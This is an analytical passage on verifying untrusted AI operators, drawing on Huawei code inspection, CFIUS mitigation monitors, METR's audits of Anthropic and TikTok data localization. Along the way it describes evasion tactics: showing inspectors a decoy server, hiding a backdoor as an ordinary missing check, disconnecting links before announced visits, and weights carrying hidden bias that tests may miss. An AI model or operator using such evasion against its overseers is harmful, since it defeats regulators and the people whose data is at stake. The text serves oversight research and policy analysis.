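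**The inspected code must be the code that runs.** Huawei sold equipment to British phone companies, which ran it themselves, so the NCSC could hope to compare the source code with the binary on a machine that Huawei did not control. In the hospital example, the AI company runs the servers itself. It could show inspectors a server running the inspected code while a different server handles the hospitals' requests. Build matching gives the regulator the correct hash, but the regulator still needs another way to find out what the servers used by the hospitals are running.

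Huawei's base station software showed that source code can mislead reviewers. Some standard functions copy data without checking whether it fits in the space available, which can let an attacker take over the machine. Huawei required its programmers to use safer versions, but inspectors found lines that redefined the name of a safe function so that it called an unsafe one. A reviewer who had not seen those lines would have thought the program was doing the check. The HCSEC Oversight Board wrote that some developers "may be actively working to hide bad coding practice".

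If programmers can do this to get around an internal rule, a saboteur can too. A deliberate backdoor may be just a missing check, which would look like one more accidental flaw in software that has hundreds of them. Inspectors could find it and have it fixed without learning that somebody had put it there on purpose.

Inspectors can also miss flaws in the code they examine. In 2019 the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre, which inspects Huawei products used in the UK, reported significantly more vulnerabilities than the year before. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre attributed the increase to the evaluation centre's growing effectiveness and its analysis of some particularly badly written components, and did not think Huawei's products had become worse. Earlier inspections had therefore probably missed flaws that were already there.

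Reviewers need to see updates before they take effect. The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury aimed to evaluate each relevant product at least once every two years, which left plenty of time for the code to change between evaluations. In 2019, the four British phone companies that used Huawei's 5G base station had five versions of its software between them. Huawei said that these all came from one product line, but the HCSEC Oversight Board noted that the patches were extremely large, so the inspectors had to analyse a different body of code for each company.

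The inspectors did not always have a veto either. In one case they found problems with a system for handling text messages, and the phone company installed it anyway. The company expected to upgrade to the next version the centre would evaluate, but had not done so by the time of the HCSEC Oversight Board's 2018 report.

Urgent updates are difficult under any inspection scheme. If attackers are already exploiting a flaw, each day spent reviewing the fix leaves customers exposed for another day. But if urgent updates can skip review, a hostile company can avoid inspection by calling any update urgent. Antivirus software is an extreme case because its detection rules can change daily, so a two-day review would always leave customers two days behind the latest threats.

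An agreement can let urgent updates through immediately but require that they be reversible and reviewed soon afterwards. It can also limit what an urgent update may change, for example by allowing new detection rules but no new program code. Reviewers can check a small change much faster than a whole product if they already know the rest of the code. However, a later review does not help if an update can do its harm within an hour, for example by copying a database of patient records.

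Rushed fixes are risky even when nobody intends harm. In 2019 the centre found critical flaws in Huawei's fixed-line broadband equipment. Huawei patched them within the agreed time, but the patch added a command that switched off other layers of protection. In the hospital example, an urgent change to a filter could cause a similar problem, and the regulator might have only hours to review it.

### What inspection achieved

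Huawei argued in its *Media Statement Regarding the 2019 HCSEC Oversight Board Report* that finding problems shows that inspection works. The Oversight Board agreed, and I think the record partly supports them.

 

British phone companies received hundreds of specific warnings that they would not otherwise have had. In rare cases, when a flaw mattered to the whole country, the centre could withhold the full details from Huawei until the UK had dealt with the risk, as happened in 2019. The HCSEC Oversight Board said it could give even limited assurance only because the centre had made the defects fairly well understood. In 2019, the NCSC used this knowledge to tell Huawei how to fix equipment already in British networks.

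Inspection also makes it harder to hide things. If inspectors have the complete code and builds that match it, a company can no longer put a backdoor anywhere it likes. It has to disguise the backdoor well enough to fool specialists who can return to the same code year after year, and keep its own honest programmers from finding and removing it. A state might still manage this, but it would need more skill and more people who could keep a secret.

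For most of the Huawei centre's public record, this deterrent was weaker than it looked. Until 2017 Huawei could have hidden code by not sending it, and until the builds matched it could have shipped a different program from the one inspected. Closing those gaps took about eight years from the first attempt in 2011, even with Huawei cooperating, and they were closed only for certain products. The centre completed 42 product evaluations in 2019, about one for each member of staff. Inspecting an AI operator that changes its filters and prompts every week would require a much faster process.

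## Independent monitors and auditors

Code inspectors examine a program at intervals, and the company can change the program, its staff or its practices between inspections. Many mitigation agreements therefore place people in or close to the company to monitor whether it keeps its promises.

### Who watches the company

An agreement can create several posts:

| Role | Who fills it | Task |
|---|---|---|
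| Security officer | An employee | Handles routine compliance and reports suspected violations to the government |
| Security director | A member of the board | Makes sure that the company's strategic decisions fit the agreement |
| Proxy holder | A US citizen who votes the foreign owner's shares | Takes the owner's place in running the company, except for a few major decisions |
| Third-party monitor | An outside firm | Works with the company continuously and reports to the government |
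| Third-party auditor | An outside firm | Determines whether the company complied during a set period |

The company nominates security officers, security directors and outside firms, and the federal agencies in charge of the agreement can accept or reject its candidates. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) describes one agreement that gave a company 14 days to propose a security officer. The candidate had to live in the US, hold no second nationality and be eligible for a Secret-level clearance. The agencies can also comment on an outside monitor's work plan, but the monitor's contract is with the company, which pays the monitor.

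The U.S. Code requires CFIUS to ensure that such a monitor owes the company no fiduciary duty, meaning no legal duty to put the company's interests first. Some agreements also require the company to prevent or disclose conflicts of interest. A monitor that wants its contract renewed still has a commercial reason to be accommodating. Dismissal rules depend on the agreement, and most agreements are confidential. A careful agreement would require the government's consent before the company could dismiss the monitor.

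Owners sometimes undermine the oversight itself. In 2024 CFIUS reached an $8.5 million settlement with a company it did not name, whose majority shareholders had removed all the independent directors. This left the company without a security director and its security committee unable to function. An empty seat is easier for CFIUS to notice than a monitor who stays in the job but asks fewer questions.

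Unlike the other four, proxy holders take over most of the foreign owner's votes. The owner keeps its shares but loses the normal way of giving the company orders. The US uses this arrangement mainly for companies that do classified work. It would help less with an AI company whose engineers remain in the owner's country, because the same people would still train the model.

Government officials can usually inspect companies themselves too. GAO reviewed 19 agreements, a sample too small to represent the rest. Sixteen gave the government the right to enter facilities, examine records and systems, and interview staff, while only eight required an outside monitor or auditor. Officials often bring specialists, such as Navy engineers or Army chemists. However, they first coordinate with the company and draw up an agenda. With a week's notice, the hospital company could disconnect an undeclared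 link before the visit and reconnect it afterwards.

A monitor who is present every week is harder to prepare for, and can ask engineers why they changed the system prompt. How much this helps depends on the task. One agreement in GAO's sample required a company to replace certain software and hire a monitor to review the replacement on site. That task is finite, and a competent person can check whether the old software is gone. A monitor told to ensure that a chatbot never favours its owner's drugs would face the same testing problem that regulators already have, even when working on site.

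### What the US record shows

The number of active agreements rose from about five in 2000 to almost 230 in 2022, according to GAO, and roughly quadrupled in the last ten of those years. Most agreements have no end date, so they accumulate.

GAO found that CFIUS had no documented, committee-wide process for deciding how to respond to violations or for reviewing whether old agreements still served a purpose. Officials said that the lack of a process for responding to violations had caused difficulties in certain cases. The Treasury planned to roughly double its monitoring staff, but it had based the increase on an estimate and had not assessed its needs. It accepted all five of GAO's recommendations. MLex (2026) reports that staffing for the Treasury's whole CFIUS programme then rose from 88 full-time posts in fiscal 2023 to 122 in fiscal 2024.

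The following figures for the two latest years come from CFIUS's *Annual Report to Congress* and from summaries by MLex and the law firms Dechert, Pillsbury and Wiley Rein:

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Notices cleared with a mitigation agreement | 16 | 15 |
| Active agreements and conditions at year-end | 242 | 234 |
| Site visits | 79 | 40 |
| Agreements terminated | 25 | 23 |
| Civil penalties disclosed | 5 | 0 |

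At 40 visits a year, inspectors would take about six years to cover all 234 agreements, if no company had two visits. At the 2024 rate, they would take three years. MLex points out that 2024 was the exceptional year. Without it, the average for 2021 to 2025 is 39 visits, so the halving in 2025 returned inspections to their usual low rate.

Dechert's *CFIUS Annual Report 2026* shows that the share of notices cleared with mitigation dropped from about 15% in 2023 to about 8% in 2024, before President Trump returned to office. The White House's policy against open-ended agreements may therefore have contributed to the fall, but it did not start it.

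Colin Costello, a lawyer at Freshfields who used to represent the intelligence agencies at CFIUS, told MLex that a main target of the policy is "zombie" agreements, whose original risk has faded or now falls under other rules. Ending these agreements could free officials to visit companies that matter more. He expects less change in how the government punishes violations.

The penalty figures are hard to interpret. Pillsbury warns that CFIUS may have imposed penalties for 2025 even though none have been disclosed, and CFIUS acknowledges that many violations draw no penalty. Such leniency can be sensible, because a company that expects a fine for every mistake will stop reporting mistakes. According to Costello, companies report most violations themselves, and the government often forgives a first offence.

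Self-reporting makes the record weak evidence about deceptive operators. The statistics include careless companies that find and report their own errors, but a deceptive company appears only if somebody else finds the violation, and nobody outside the company knows how many went unnoticed. Monitoring firms could in principle fill this gap with their own results, but they sell the service, and the findings behind their success stories are usually confidential. An account of a violation that a monitor found against the company's wishes would be much stronger evidence than a client's satisfaction.

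### The T-Mobile penalty

In August 2024, CFIUS announced its largest penalty, $60 million, against T-Mobile US, whose main owner is Deutsche Telekom of Germany, an allied country. T-Mobile had signed an agreement in 2018 to win approval for its merger with the American phone company Sprint.

According to CFIUS, between August 2020 and June 2021 T-Mobile failed to take appropriate measures against unauthorised access to certain sensitive data. It also failed to report some incidents promptly, which delayed the committee's efforts to investigate and limit the damage. CFIUS concluded that the violations had harmed national security, but did not describe the harm.

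T-Mobile blamed technical problems that arose while it was combining its systems with Sprint's. It said the problems affected information from a small number of law enforcement requests, that the information never left the law enforcement community, and that it reported the matter in good time. The two sides disagreed about how quickly T-Mobile reported, but by both accounts it did report at least some incidents. Neither has publicly credited a monitor or a site visit with discovering the incidents.

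The case shows that CFIUS will punish a large company for poor security and late reports, which may well improve the habits of other companies that want to stay on good terms with the government. It provides little evidence about whether the same system would catch an owner that planned the access and never intended to report it. Four years also passed between the first incidents and the announcement of the penalty.

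### When penalties deter cheating

T-Mobile's revenue in 2023 was about $78 billion, so $60 million was less than seven hours' takings. Whether a fine of that size deters anyone depends on what the violation is worth and how likely the government is to detect it. Gary Becker set out the standard economic treatment in *Crime and Punishment: An Economic Approach* (1968). In its simplest form, an operator that cares only about its average profit will comply if

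p × F > G

where p is the probability of detection, F is the penalty and G is the gain from cheating.

Suppose the hospital company could save $2 million a year by neglecting its access controls, and would pay $60 million if caught. Cheating stops being worthwhile once p, the chance of being caught in a given year, exceeds 2/60, or about 3.3%. At the 2025 rate, the company has about a 17% chance of a site visit in any year. If a visit has a one-in-five chance of exposing the neglect, p is about 3.4%, just above the threshold.

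It is enough only if detection always leads to the full penalty. If CFIUS fined half of the violators it caught and let the others off with a warning, the expected penalty would fall to about $1 million, and the company would do better by cheating. A monitor who raised the chance of detection to 10% would more than restore the deterrent. Even mediocre monitoring can therefore deter an operator that cheats to save money, if the penalties are large and fairly reliable.

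Suppose a rival state would pay $500 million for the medical records of defence ministry employees. Its company's US business is worth $300 million, and the owner has nothing else that American courts can reach. F therefore cannot exceed $300 million in practice, whatever fine a court imposes. Deterrence would require a detection probability of 500/300, or about 167%, which is impossible. The state comes out ahead even if CFIUS is certain to catch it and take the whole business.

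Raising the maximum fine does not solve this. Under rules in force since December 2024, the maximum for breaching a new agreement is the greatest of $5 million, the value of the deal, and the value of the violator's stake in the US business. Even that could be less than the gain to an intelligence service. A state might also fear sanctions or the exposure of its agents, and these consequences belong in F as well. But it could reimburse the company's fine, or threaten managers at home with something worse.

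Even when no detection rate is high enough to deter a violation, monitoring can limit the damage by ending the violation early. This works for harm that builds up slowly, such as biased recommendations over several years. It does little against a quick theft of records, so the government has to keep those records out of the company's reach.

### State-owned companies

The US government has also argued that monitors are unlikely to catch a state-backed violator. The main court case is *Pacific Networks v. FCC*, which the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, decided in August 2023. Pacific Networks and its subsidiary ComNet provided communications services in the US and ultimately belonged to CITIC, a Chinese state-owned conglomerate. In 2009 they gave the Justice and Homeland Security departments written security assurances. In 2022 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses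 phone companies, revoked their authorisations.

The companies argued that the FCC should have considered further conditions before revoking their authorisations. The FCC answered that conditions would not work because an agreement depends on the company to cooperate and tell the truth, and it had found that these companies lacked candour and reliability. It also believed that monitoring could not reliably detect covert, state-backed evasion. The court upheld the revocation.

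The decision is weaker evidence against monitoring than it sounds. The judges asked whether the FCC's conclusion was reasonable and had enough support, and American courts defer considerably to the executive on national security. They did not have to find that monitoring fails, and nobody had tried a stronger form of it on these companies.

Even so, the reasoning fits the technology fairly well. A phone company can copy calls without changing what customers hear, just as the hospital service could copy conversations without changing its answers. A monitor who relies on the logs and managers that the company provides would probably see nothing wrong. US officials also rejected the agreement TikTok proposed, partly because they thought TikTok's code and data flows were too large to monitor. The argument is weaker against a monitor with independent evidence, such as data from its own equipment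 on every cable that leaves the building.

### Outside auditors of AI companies

Some AI companies have started voluntarily giving access to outside evaluators. The best documented arrangement is between Anthropic, the American developer of Claude, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI. METR's access has varied widely between assessments, so comparing them can show what difference access makes.

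METR (2026) evaluated a model called Claude Mythos 5 with little more than access to its programming interface (API), through which software sends requests to the model. METR relied partly on a small amount of extra information from Anthropic. It gave the model 38 of its hardest software tasks but could not establish an upper limit on the model's capabilities because it did not have enough difficult tasks.

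In October 2026 METR's staff read a version of Anthropic's August risk report that the public could not see. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined the company's claim that there was little risk of its models causing a catastrophe by pursuing aims their developers did not intend. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, and less because of its safeguards or training methods. After reading examples missing from the public version, they thought Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

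An outsider with only the public version would thus have judged the monitoring too favourably, which is a good argument for giving auditors confidential material. But the reviewers relied solely on a document that Anthropic wrote, and Anthropic chose to include the unflattering examples. A deceptive operator would have left them out of both versions. Anthropic also had the right to veto or redact the review, although it made no redactions and Jurkovic and colleagues kept all their conclusions.

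METR had much closer contact with Anthropic for its next assessment, of how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at the company, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. This closer look led METR to disagree with Anthropic in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), where the evaluators accepted that catastrophic risk had been low in July but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

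METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, so the public cannot check most of the reasoning. Anthropic's stated reason was that the information could help other AI developers. Evaluations can be published with less redaction. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, the companies withheld nothing that mattered to the conclusions except where METR noted it in the text.

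Anthropic also dropped a planned check midway through the assessment, before METR had reached a conclusion about how the company divided its computing power between safety work and making models more capable. Under a mitigation agreement, a company that cancelled an audit halfway would probably be in breach. In this case METR could only tell the public, and even that carries a risk. Bot Mutiny reports that METR itself said its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies.

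Anthropic has since offered better terms. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news article, reports that Anthropic is giving six METR researchers company laptops, office space and internal tools, with roughly the same access as its own risk teams. Under these terms, Anthropic cannot veto publication and can demand redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. These protections are stronger than many paid monitors are likely to have, but Anthropic granted them voluntarily and no law stops it from withdrawing them.

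Financial ties are a separate problem. METR took no payment for its eleven weeks of work, only free use of Anthropic's models, which it needed mostly to analyse data. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. Anthropic is paying another evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, directly. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, notes that Accenture is also the largest user of Anthropic's programming tool, and that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic says that pooled or government funding would be better, but that neither exists yet.

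More companies will soon face these choices. Reuters reported in December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. The deadline implements the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September. The companies pledged to work with "independent external auditors or evaluators", according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month after the hiring deadline. When Stanciuc wrote in September, no standards existed for what embedded evaluators may see or must report.

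What an auditor needs to see depends on the claim:

- **Which weights are in use:** the auditor has to hash the weights on the machines that answer users.
- **How the company trained them:** the auditor needs the original training logs, and an account of what all the chips were doing so that an unlisted run leaves a gap. The check that Anthropic dropped would have covered a small part of this.
- **How the system behaves:** the auditor needs live requests and answers, including the system prompt and the routing decision for each, and has to choose the sample. Access to the weights also allows a search for hidden behaviour, though such searches can miss it.

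Live traffic is probably the hardest of these to obtain, because it contains other people's confidential information. The hospitals' patients have not agreed to let an auditor read their questions. An auditor could examine samples inside the company's building and publish only totals, but would then have to ask the public to trust it, as METR has had to.

Employee-like access gets an auditor much closer to this material than an API does, and it lets the auditor compare what different employees say. It works best with a company that wants an honest assessment, or at least has too many honest employees to stage a false one. However, the company still controls the tools. If the hospital company gave its auditor a laptop and a login, every log the auditor saw would come from the company's server, and the auditor would need another way to check whether those logs were accurate.

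## Keeping data and computers inside the country

An auditor who doubts a company's logs can do little if the servers are in the owner's country. Data localization puts the servers in the auditor's country, where the auditor can get access to them. Governments also use it to keep the data away from the foreign owner. Whether data localization succeeds depends on exactly what has to stay in the country.

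### Storage, access, administration and law

A company that promises to keep data in the country usually means that it stores the data there. That answers only one of these questions:

- **Storage:** in which country are the disks that hold the data?
- **Remote access:** who can read the data over a network, and from where?
- **Administration:** who controls the machines, including their passwords, software and logs?
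- **Law:** which governments can give orders to these people and to their employer?

Suppose the hospital company rents servers in the hospitals' own country and stores every conversation there. An inspector could visit the data centre and confirm this. But when the chatbot breaks down, an engineer in the owner's country logs in and reads recent conversations to find the fault. She can copy or photograph the text on her screen even if her computer never saves it. Her colleagues have administrator accounts on the same servers, so they can copy the whole database and then delete the log entries that would reveal this. The law in their country obliges all of them to help its security services, so the rival government can get any conversation it wants even though the company has kept its promise about storage.

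Each problem needs its own remedy. A gateway can block foreign staff or hide certain information from them, and local administrators can hold the passwords. The legal problem is the hardest to solve, because a local administrator may still work for a subsidiary whose foreign parent company takes orders from its own government.

### TikTok's European data

Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) faced these distinctions when it investigated TikTok, whose parent, ByteDance, has many of its companies and employees in China. The DPC enforces the EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), against companies with their European headquarters in Ireland. Under the GDPR, a company may send personal data abroad only if the data keeps essentially the same protection as in Europe. The EU has never recognised China's protections as adequate, so TikTok itself had to show that the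 data it sent there kept that protection.

The DPC opened its inquiry in September 2021. TikTok told the DPC that it did not store European users' data on servers in China. The servers were in Singapore and the United States, and ByteDance staff in China accessed the data remotely for work such as software engineering and maintenance. TikTok's European privacy policy at the time mentioned neither China nor the remote access.

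TikTok's legal defence was that Chinese authorities cannot lawfully compel anyone to hand over data stored outside China, though it accepted that parts of Chinese law fall short of European standards. The Data Protection Commission (2025) objected that when employees in China opened the data, computers in China processed it, and found that TikTok had not adequately assessed how Chinese law applied in that situation. TikTok also had contracts with the Chinese companies in its group, but conceded that these do not bind the Chinese authorities.

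In May 2025, the Data Protection Commission (2025) announced €530 million in fines against TikTok, with €485 million for the transfers and €45 million for the privacy policy. It gave TikTok six months to comply or stop the transfers. According to the law firm Simmons & Simmons (*Irish Data Protection Commission fines TikTok €530 million*, 2025), this was the first enforcement action over international transfers to concern remote access rather than storage.

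By then, TikTok's statement about storage had also proved wrong. In February 2025, the company discovered that it had stored some European data on servers in China. The DPC says that TikTok reported this in April, but Mulcahy (2025), the High Court judge who heard TikTok's appeal, gives the date as 21 March in *TikTok Technology Limited v Data Protection Commission*. The data came from OnCall, an internal helpdesk hosted in China, where support staff described technical problems in a free text field and, in a limited number of cases, included users' personal data. TikTok told the DPC that it had since deleted the data.

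A year before the discovery, the DPC had asked TikTok whether remote access from China involved storing any data there, even temporarily. TikTok may have answered in good faith, since a company that checks its main databases can easily overlook a helpdesk. But the DPC learned of the storage only because TikTok reported it. A company that wanted to deceive the regulator could have kept quiet, and Irish inspectors could hardly have searched a server in China.

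The fines did not cover this storage. In July 2025, the DPC opened a second inquiry, which will also consider whether TikTok met its duty to cooperate with the regulator (Data Protection Commission, *DPC announces inquiry into TikTok Technology Limited’s transfers*, 2025). The inquiry has included an inspection at TikTok's offices, according to the law firm McCann FitzGerald's *DPC Annual Report 2025* (2026).

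TikTok (2025) replied that the decision mainly concerned a period before Project Clover, its €12 billion programme to protect European data, which began in 2023. It also said it had never received a request from the Chinese authorities for European users' data and had never given them any. The point about timing is partly fair, because the DPC's findings cover transfers only up to May 2023. But the DPC also considered the later measures when deciding whether to stop the transfers. It objected that employees in China could still read personal data "in plain text", so the authorities might get it from them.

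TikTok's second point is hard to check. The manager who handles official requests for data outside the US testified that he knew of none from China for European data, but he might never hear about a secret order to an individual engineer. As with Kaspersky, the absence of past orders would not rule out a future one.

Project Clover restricts remote access. Delano's *Tiktok hit with €530m fine* describes data centres in Norway, Ireland and the United States, with security gateways that keep employees in China from seeing sensitive data such as phone numbers. These employees can still see what TikTok calls less confidential data: public posts, summary statistics and information that the platform needs to work across borders. TikTok says it pseudonymises all of this data, replacing identifying details so that staff cannot tell which user it concerns.

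TikTok engaged NCC Group, a European cybersecurity firm, to check these protections. The firm monitors data flows and has tested whether the pseudonymisation works. In a report that TikTok filed in court, a professor of IT security found the test method appropriate and in line with good industry practice. The monitoring and testing provide useful evidence about what staff in China can see, but they can't establish whether Chinese law reaches those staff, which was the central issue in the DPC's decision.

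NCC Group is also less independent than some monitors in the US system, where government agencies can reject the company's candidate. TikTok hired the firm itself, and the firm's global director of privacy gave evidence supporting TikTok's case. TikTok sent the DPC a report from NCC Group in 2023, more than a year before TikTok discovered the helpdesk problem. The helpdesk may have been outside the data flows the firm was monitoring, since it is easy to overlook a system that people don't usually think of as a database.

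TikTok told the court that it would have to move thousands of jobs out of China if it cut off access from there, and would not return to full capacity until 2029. An accountant it hired estimated about $1.7 billion in lost profits in Europe and $3.1 billion in extra staff costs elsewhere. An expert for the DPC disputed how he had calculated the losses. Even a much lower cost would help explain why companies prefer to localize storage, which is much easier to move than engineering staff.

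Mulcahy let the transfers continue during the appeal, and the Supreme Court agreed in April 2026. RTÉ reports that the High Court considered the risk to users limited and temporary, and the damage to TikTok from a suspension nearly impossible to quantify. As a condition, TikTok had to tell its users in clear language about the DPC's decision, according to Irish Legal News' *High Court*.

In June 2026, the High Court upheld both findings against TikTok. According to the law firm Arthur Cox's *The TikTok Decision* (2026), the court held that the company must be able to demonstrate adequate protection, and that a regulator can find a violation by identifying a gap in the company's assessment, without studying the foreign law itself. This greatly helps verifiers, because the DPC did not have to prove that any Chinese official had seen the data, which would have been close to impossible. A similar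 rule for AI would require an operator to prove its claims and would treat failure to do so as a violation.

But the court also set aside the orders to stop the transfers and bring the processing into compliance. The DPC had refused to consider a third expert opinion on Chinese law and had not explained why Project Clover's protections made no difference to the orders. The DPC now has to decide again what to order. The court left the amount of the fines to a separate judgment, which it delivered on 30 June. The Next Web's *Irish court tells regulator to reconsider TikTok’s China data-transfer ban* (2026) reports that TikTok could still let staff in China access the data at that point, nearly five years after the inquiry began.

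### What localization reveals about an AI system

Remote access is a bigger problem for an AI service than for a video app, because most of what users send to a chatbot is free text. Removing every identifying detail from a doctor's question about a 58-year-old transport minister with a rare blood disease is much harder than hiding a database column of phone numbers, which is fairly easy. Users of a hospital chatbot would routinely do what TikTok's staff did by mistake in the helpdesk.

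Localization governs this text and the logs made from it, but by itself it shows nothing about the model. The hospital company could fine-tune the model's weights abroad on the owner's marketing material, then copy them to servers in the hospitals' country. The model would recommend the owner's drug without sending any data abroad. Most localization rules restrict what leaves the country, so they would not stop the company from bringing in a corrupted model.

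Even so, keeping the servers in the country gives a verifier opportunities it would not have if they were abroad. Inspectors can enter the building, hash the weights on the machines and compare the other software with the code they have reviewed. They can arrive without notice, and a court can order the staff to let them in. The operator could still forward the hospitals' requests to a different model elsewhere, but the requests would have to travel over a cable that the verifier may be watching.

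Measuring outgoing traffic works better for detecting large leaks than small ones. A model with 100 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 200 gigabytes. If the hospitals send a million requests a month, and each request and its answer total 4,000 characters, the month's conversations take up about 4 gigabytes. A single conversation takes up about 4 kilobytes, one fifty-millionth the size of the model. A meter on the cable would probably detect somebody copying the model abroad, and might detect a copy of all the conversations if the service normally sends little else, but it would not detect the minister's conversation inside a bug report.

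If the operator encrypts the traffic, the meter shows only how much data leaves and where it goes first. The verifier could allow connections only to a short list of addresses. But data could still leak through any permitted connection, and an operator with engineers abroad will ask for several.

Local servers also make it easier to preserve records. The verifier can require the service to copy each log entry immediately to a separate machine that the operator cannot alter, so a copy survives if an administrator later deletes the original. The operator's software still writes the entries, so it could leave some out or falsify them. The hospitals can detect omissions by comparing the number of requests they sent with the number in the log. To detect false entries, they can keep some of the answers they received and compare them with the logged text.

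These checks need inspectors, equipment and legal powers as well as the localization rule. If a government only requires local storage, it adds the cost of extra data centres but gets very little of the evidence the checks would provide.

### Running the model without the operator

A verifier can go further and remove the operator. If the developer publishes the weights, the hospitals can run the model on their own computers or pay a host they trust to run it. The developer then never receives their questions.

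Many American companies now use Chinese open-weight models, whose weights can be downloaded. In November 2026, the Republican chairs of two US House committees published a report on the trend, which The Record covered in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). The chairs found that startups and large companies, including Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, choose these models because they are cheap, work well and are easy to customise. They called the trend a security risk and recommended building up American open models and barring Chinese ones from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure.

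How much a customer must trust the Chinese developer depends heavily on who runs the model. If the hospitals use the developer's own online service, they face all the problems of relying on an untrusted operator. If they run the weights themselves, they can verify the identity claim by comparing the hash of the file they load with the published one. They also write the system prompt, choose the filters and decide when to update, so the model they tested stays the same until they replace it.

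The hospitals can also largely control where the data goes. Weights are just numbers, so they cannot open a network connection. The software around them can, but the hospitals choose that software and can run it on machines with no route to the internet. Some file formats for weights can run hidden code when opened, so the hospitals should use a format that holds only numbers. If they let the model send emails or browse the web, it could use those tools to send data out.

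The hospitals have to trust the host instead of the developer. An American cloud company that runs the model for them becomes the operator, and it could save money by secretly substituting a smaller model. But it has less reason than a hostile state to steal patient records, and American courts can reach its assets and managers. Random checks and fines, which do little against a state-backed operator, are therefore much more likely to work against this company.

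Self-hosting would not show the hospitals how the developer made the model. If the developer built in a bias towards a certain drug before publishing the weights, every copy has it, including those on American servers. The hospitals would also not know whether tests can find behaviour that someone has deliberately hidden in the weights.

With their own copy of the weights, they would at least be better able to look for deception. They can question the model privately as often as they like, so the developer cannot recognise a tester and send back special answers. Researchers elsewhere can test the same file and share what they find. The developer would have to build any deception into the weights in advance, without knowing which tests people will run.

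This affects the case for the chairs' recommendations. If a company runs a Chinese model on its own isolated servers, the better reasons for a ban are that the model may contain hidden behaviour and that the company may come to depend on it. The risk of its data reaching China is not a good reason in that case. The better reasons are strongest for sensitive infrastructure, where one rare failure could do great damage, and weaker for a company that uses the model to summarise restaurant reviews and can tolerate a few bad summaries.

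The chairs also warned that removing the models later would take years. Britain gave itself about seven years to remove Huawei from its 5G networks. Replacing a model should be easier than replacing equipment on thousands of masts, but a company that has fine-tuned a model and built products around it would have to redo and retest much of that work.

Self-hosting requires the developer to hand over the weights, and a company that sells access to a closed model has good reasons to refuse. Anyone with a copy can run it without paying, study it, or fine-tune it to remove its safeguards, and the company cannot get the copy back. The company might reasonably fear that a foreign government would pass the weights to a domestic competitor, and its own government might forbid the export. Because a company could refuse for any of these reasons, refusal is poor evidence that it is hiding something.

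One compromise is for a host that both sides trust to hold the weights and run the model in the verifier's country, without giving the weights to the verifier or the conversations to the developer. A US regulator and a Chinese company may have difficulty finding such a host. The developer would also want to approve and install its own updates, and each update would bring in new weights that the verifier has not tested.

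## TikTok in the United States: all three arrangements applied to a recommendation algorithm

TikTok and the US government spent more than two years discussing an arrangement much like this compromise, with the American cloud company Oracle as the host. The plan combined code inspection, outside oversight and data localization. Because it centred on a trained model, it is the closest a government has come to using the three older arrangements on an AI system. The government rejected the plan, and in January 2026 a joint venture with mostly American owners took over the US app. Gordon (2026) observed in *Why China's ByteDance could be a big winner in its TikTok deal* that the new arrangement looks a lot like the one ByteDance had proposed years earlier.

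### How TikTok chooses videos

About 170 million Americans use TikTok each month. For each user, a recommendation engine gathers a pool of candidate videos, then uses trained models to score and rank them by their likely appeal. The D.C. Circuit's *TikTok Inc. and ByteDance Ltd. v. Merrick B. Garland* (2024), a ruling on the law that required TikTok's sale, describes three other influences on what people see. Software checks every video and passes doubtful ones to human moderators. Staff can promote chosen videos, which is known as heating. Filtering rules hold other videos back.

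US officials feared that China's government would use its power over ByteDance to collect data on Americans and to covertly promote or suppress videos. They named Taiwan as a likely subject. Such manipulation is hard to check for because there is no correct feed to compare with the real one. If an American sees few videos about Taiwan, the cause could be an order from Beijing, a commercial decision or the user's own lack of interest.

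### The draft agreement of August 2022

ByteDance relaunched TikTok in the US in 2018, after buying an app called Musical.ly. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) started asking about the purchase in 2019 and concluded in August 2020 that TikTok could not sufficiently reduce the risk to national security. President Trump then ordered ByteDance to sell. TikTok sued, and in February 2021 the court paused the case at both sides' request so that they could negotiate. TikTok counted at least 14 meetings or calls and nine written presentations. The last draft of the agreement is dated 23 August 2022, and the redacted text fills about 100 pages of the U.S. Supreme Court's *Joint Appendix Volume I*.

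The plan had five main parts:

1. TikTok would put its American operations under a separate subsidiary, TikTok U.S. Data Security (USDS), and the government would have to approve its key managers.
2. Oracle would host the American app and store its users' data in the US.
3. Oracle would inspect the source code, including that of the recommendation engine, and would have 180 days for its initial review.
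4. ByteDance would lose access to most personal information about American users, with some exceptions.
5. The government could order TikTok to shut down the American app in certain circumstances.

Oracle would thus have been host, code inspector and, to a large extent, monitor. Combining these roles would have let it compile the code it had reviewed and run the result itself, whereas Huawei's inspectors in Britain struggled for years to match the code they read to the programs in use. But TikTok would also have been Oracle's customer, presumably a valuable one, which raises the same doubt as with any monitor paid by the company it monitors.

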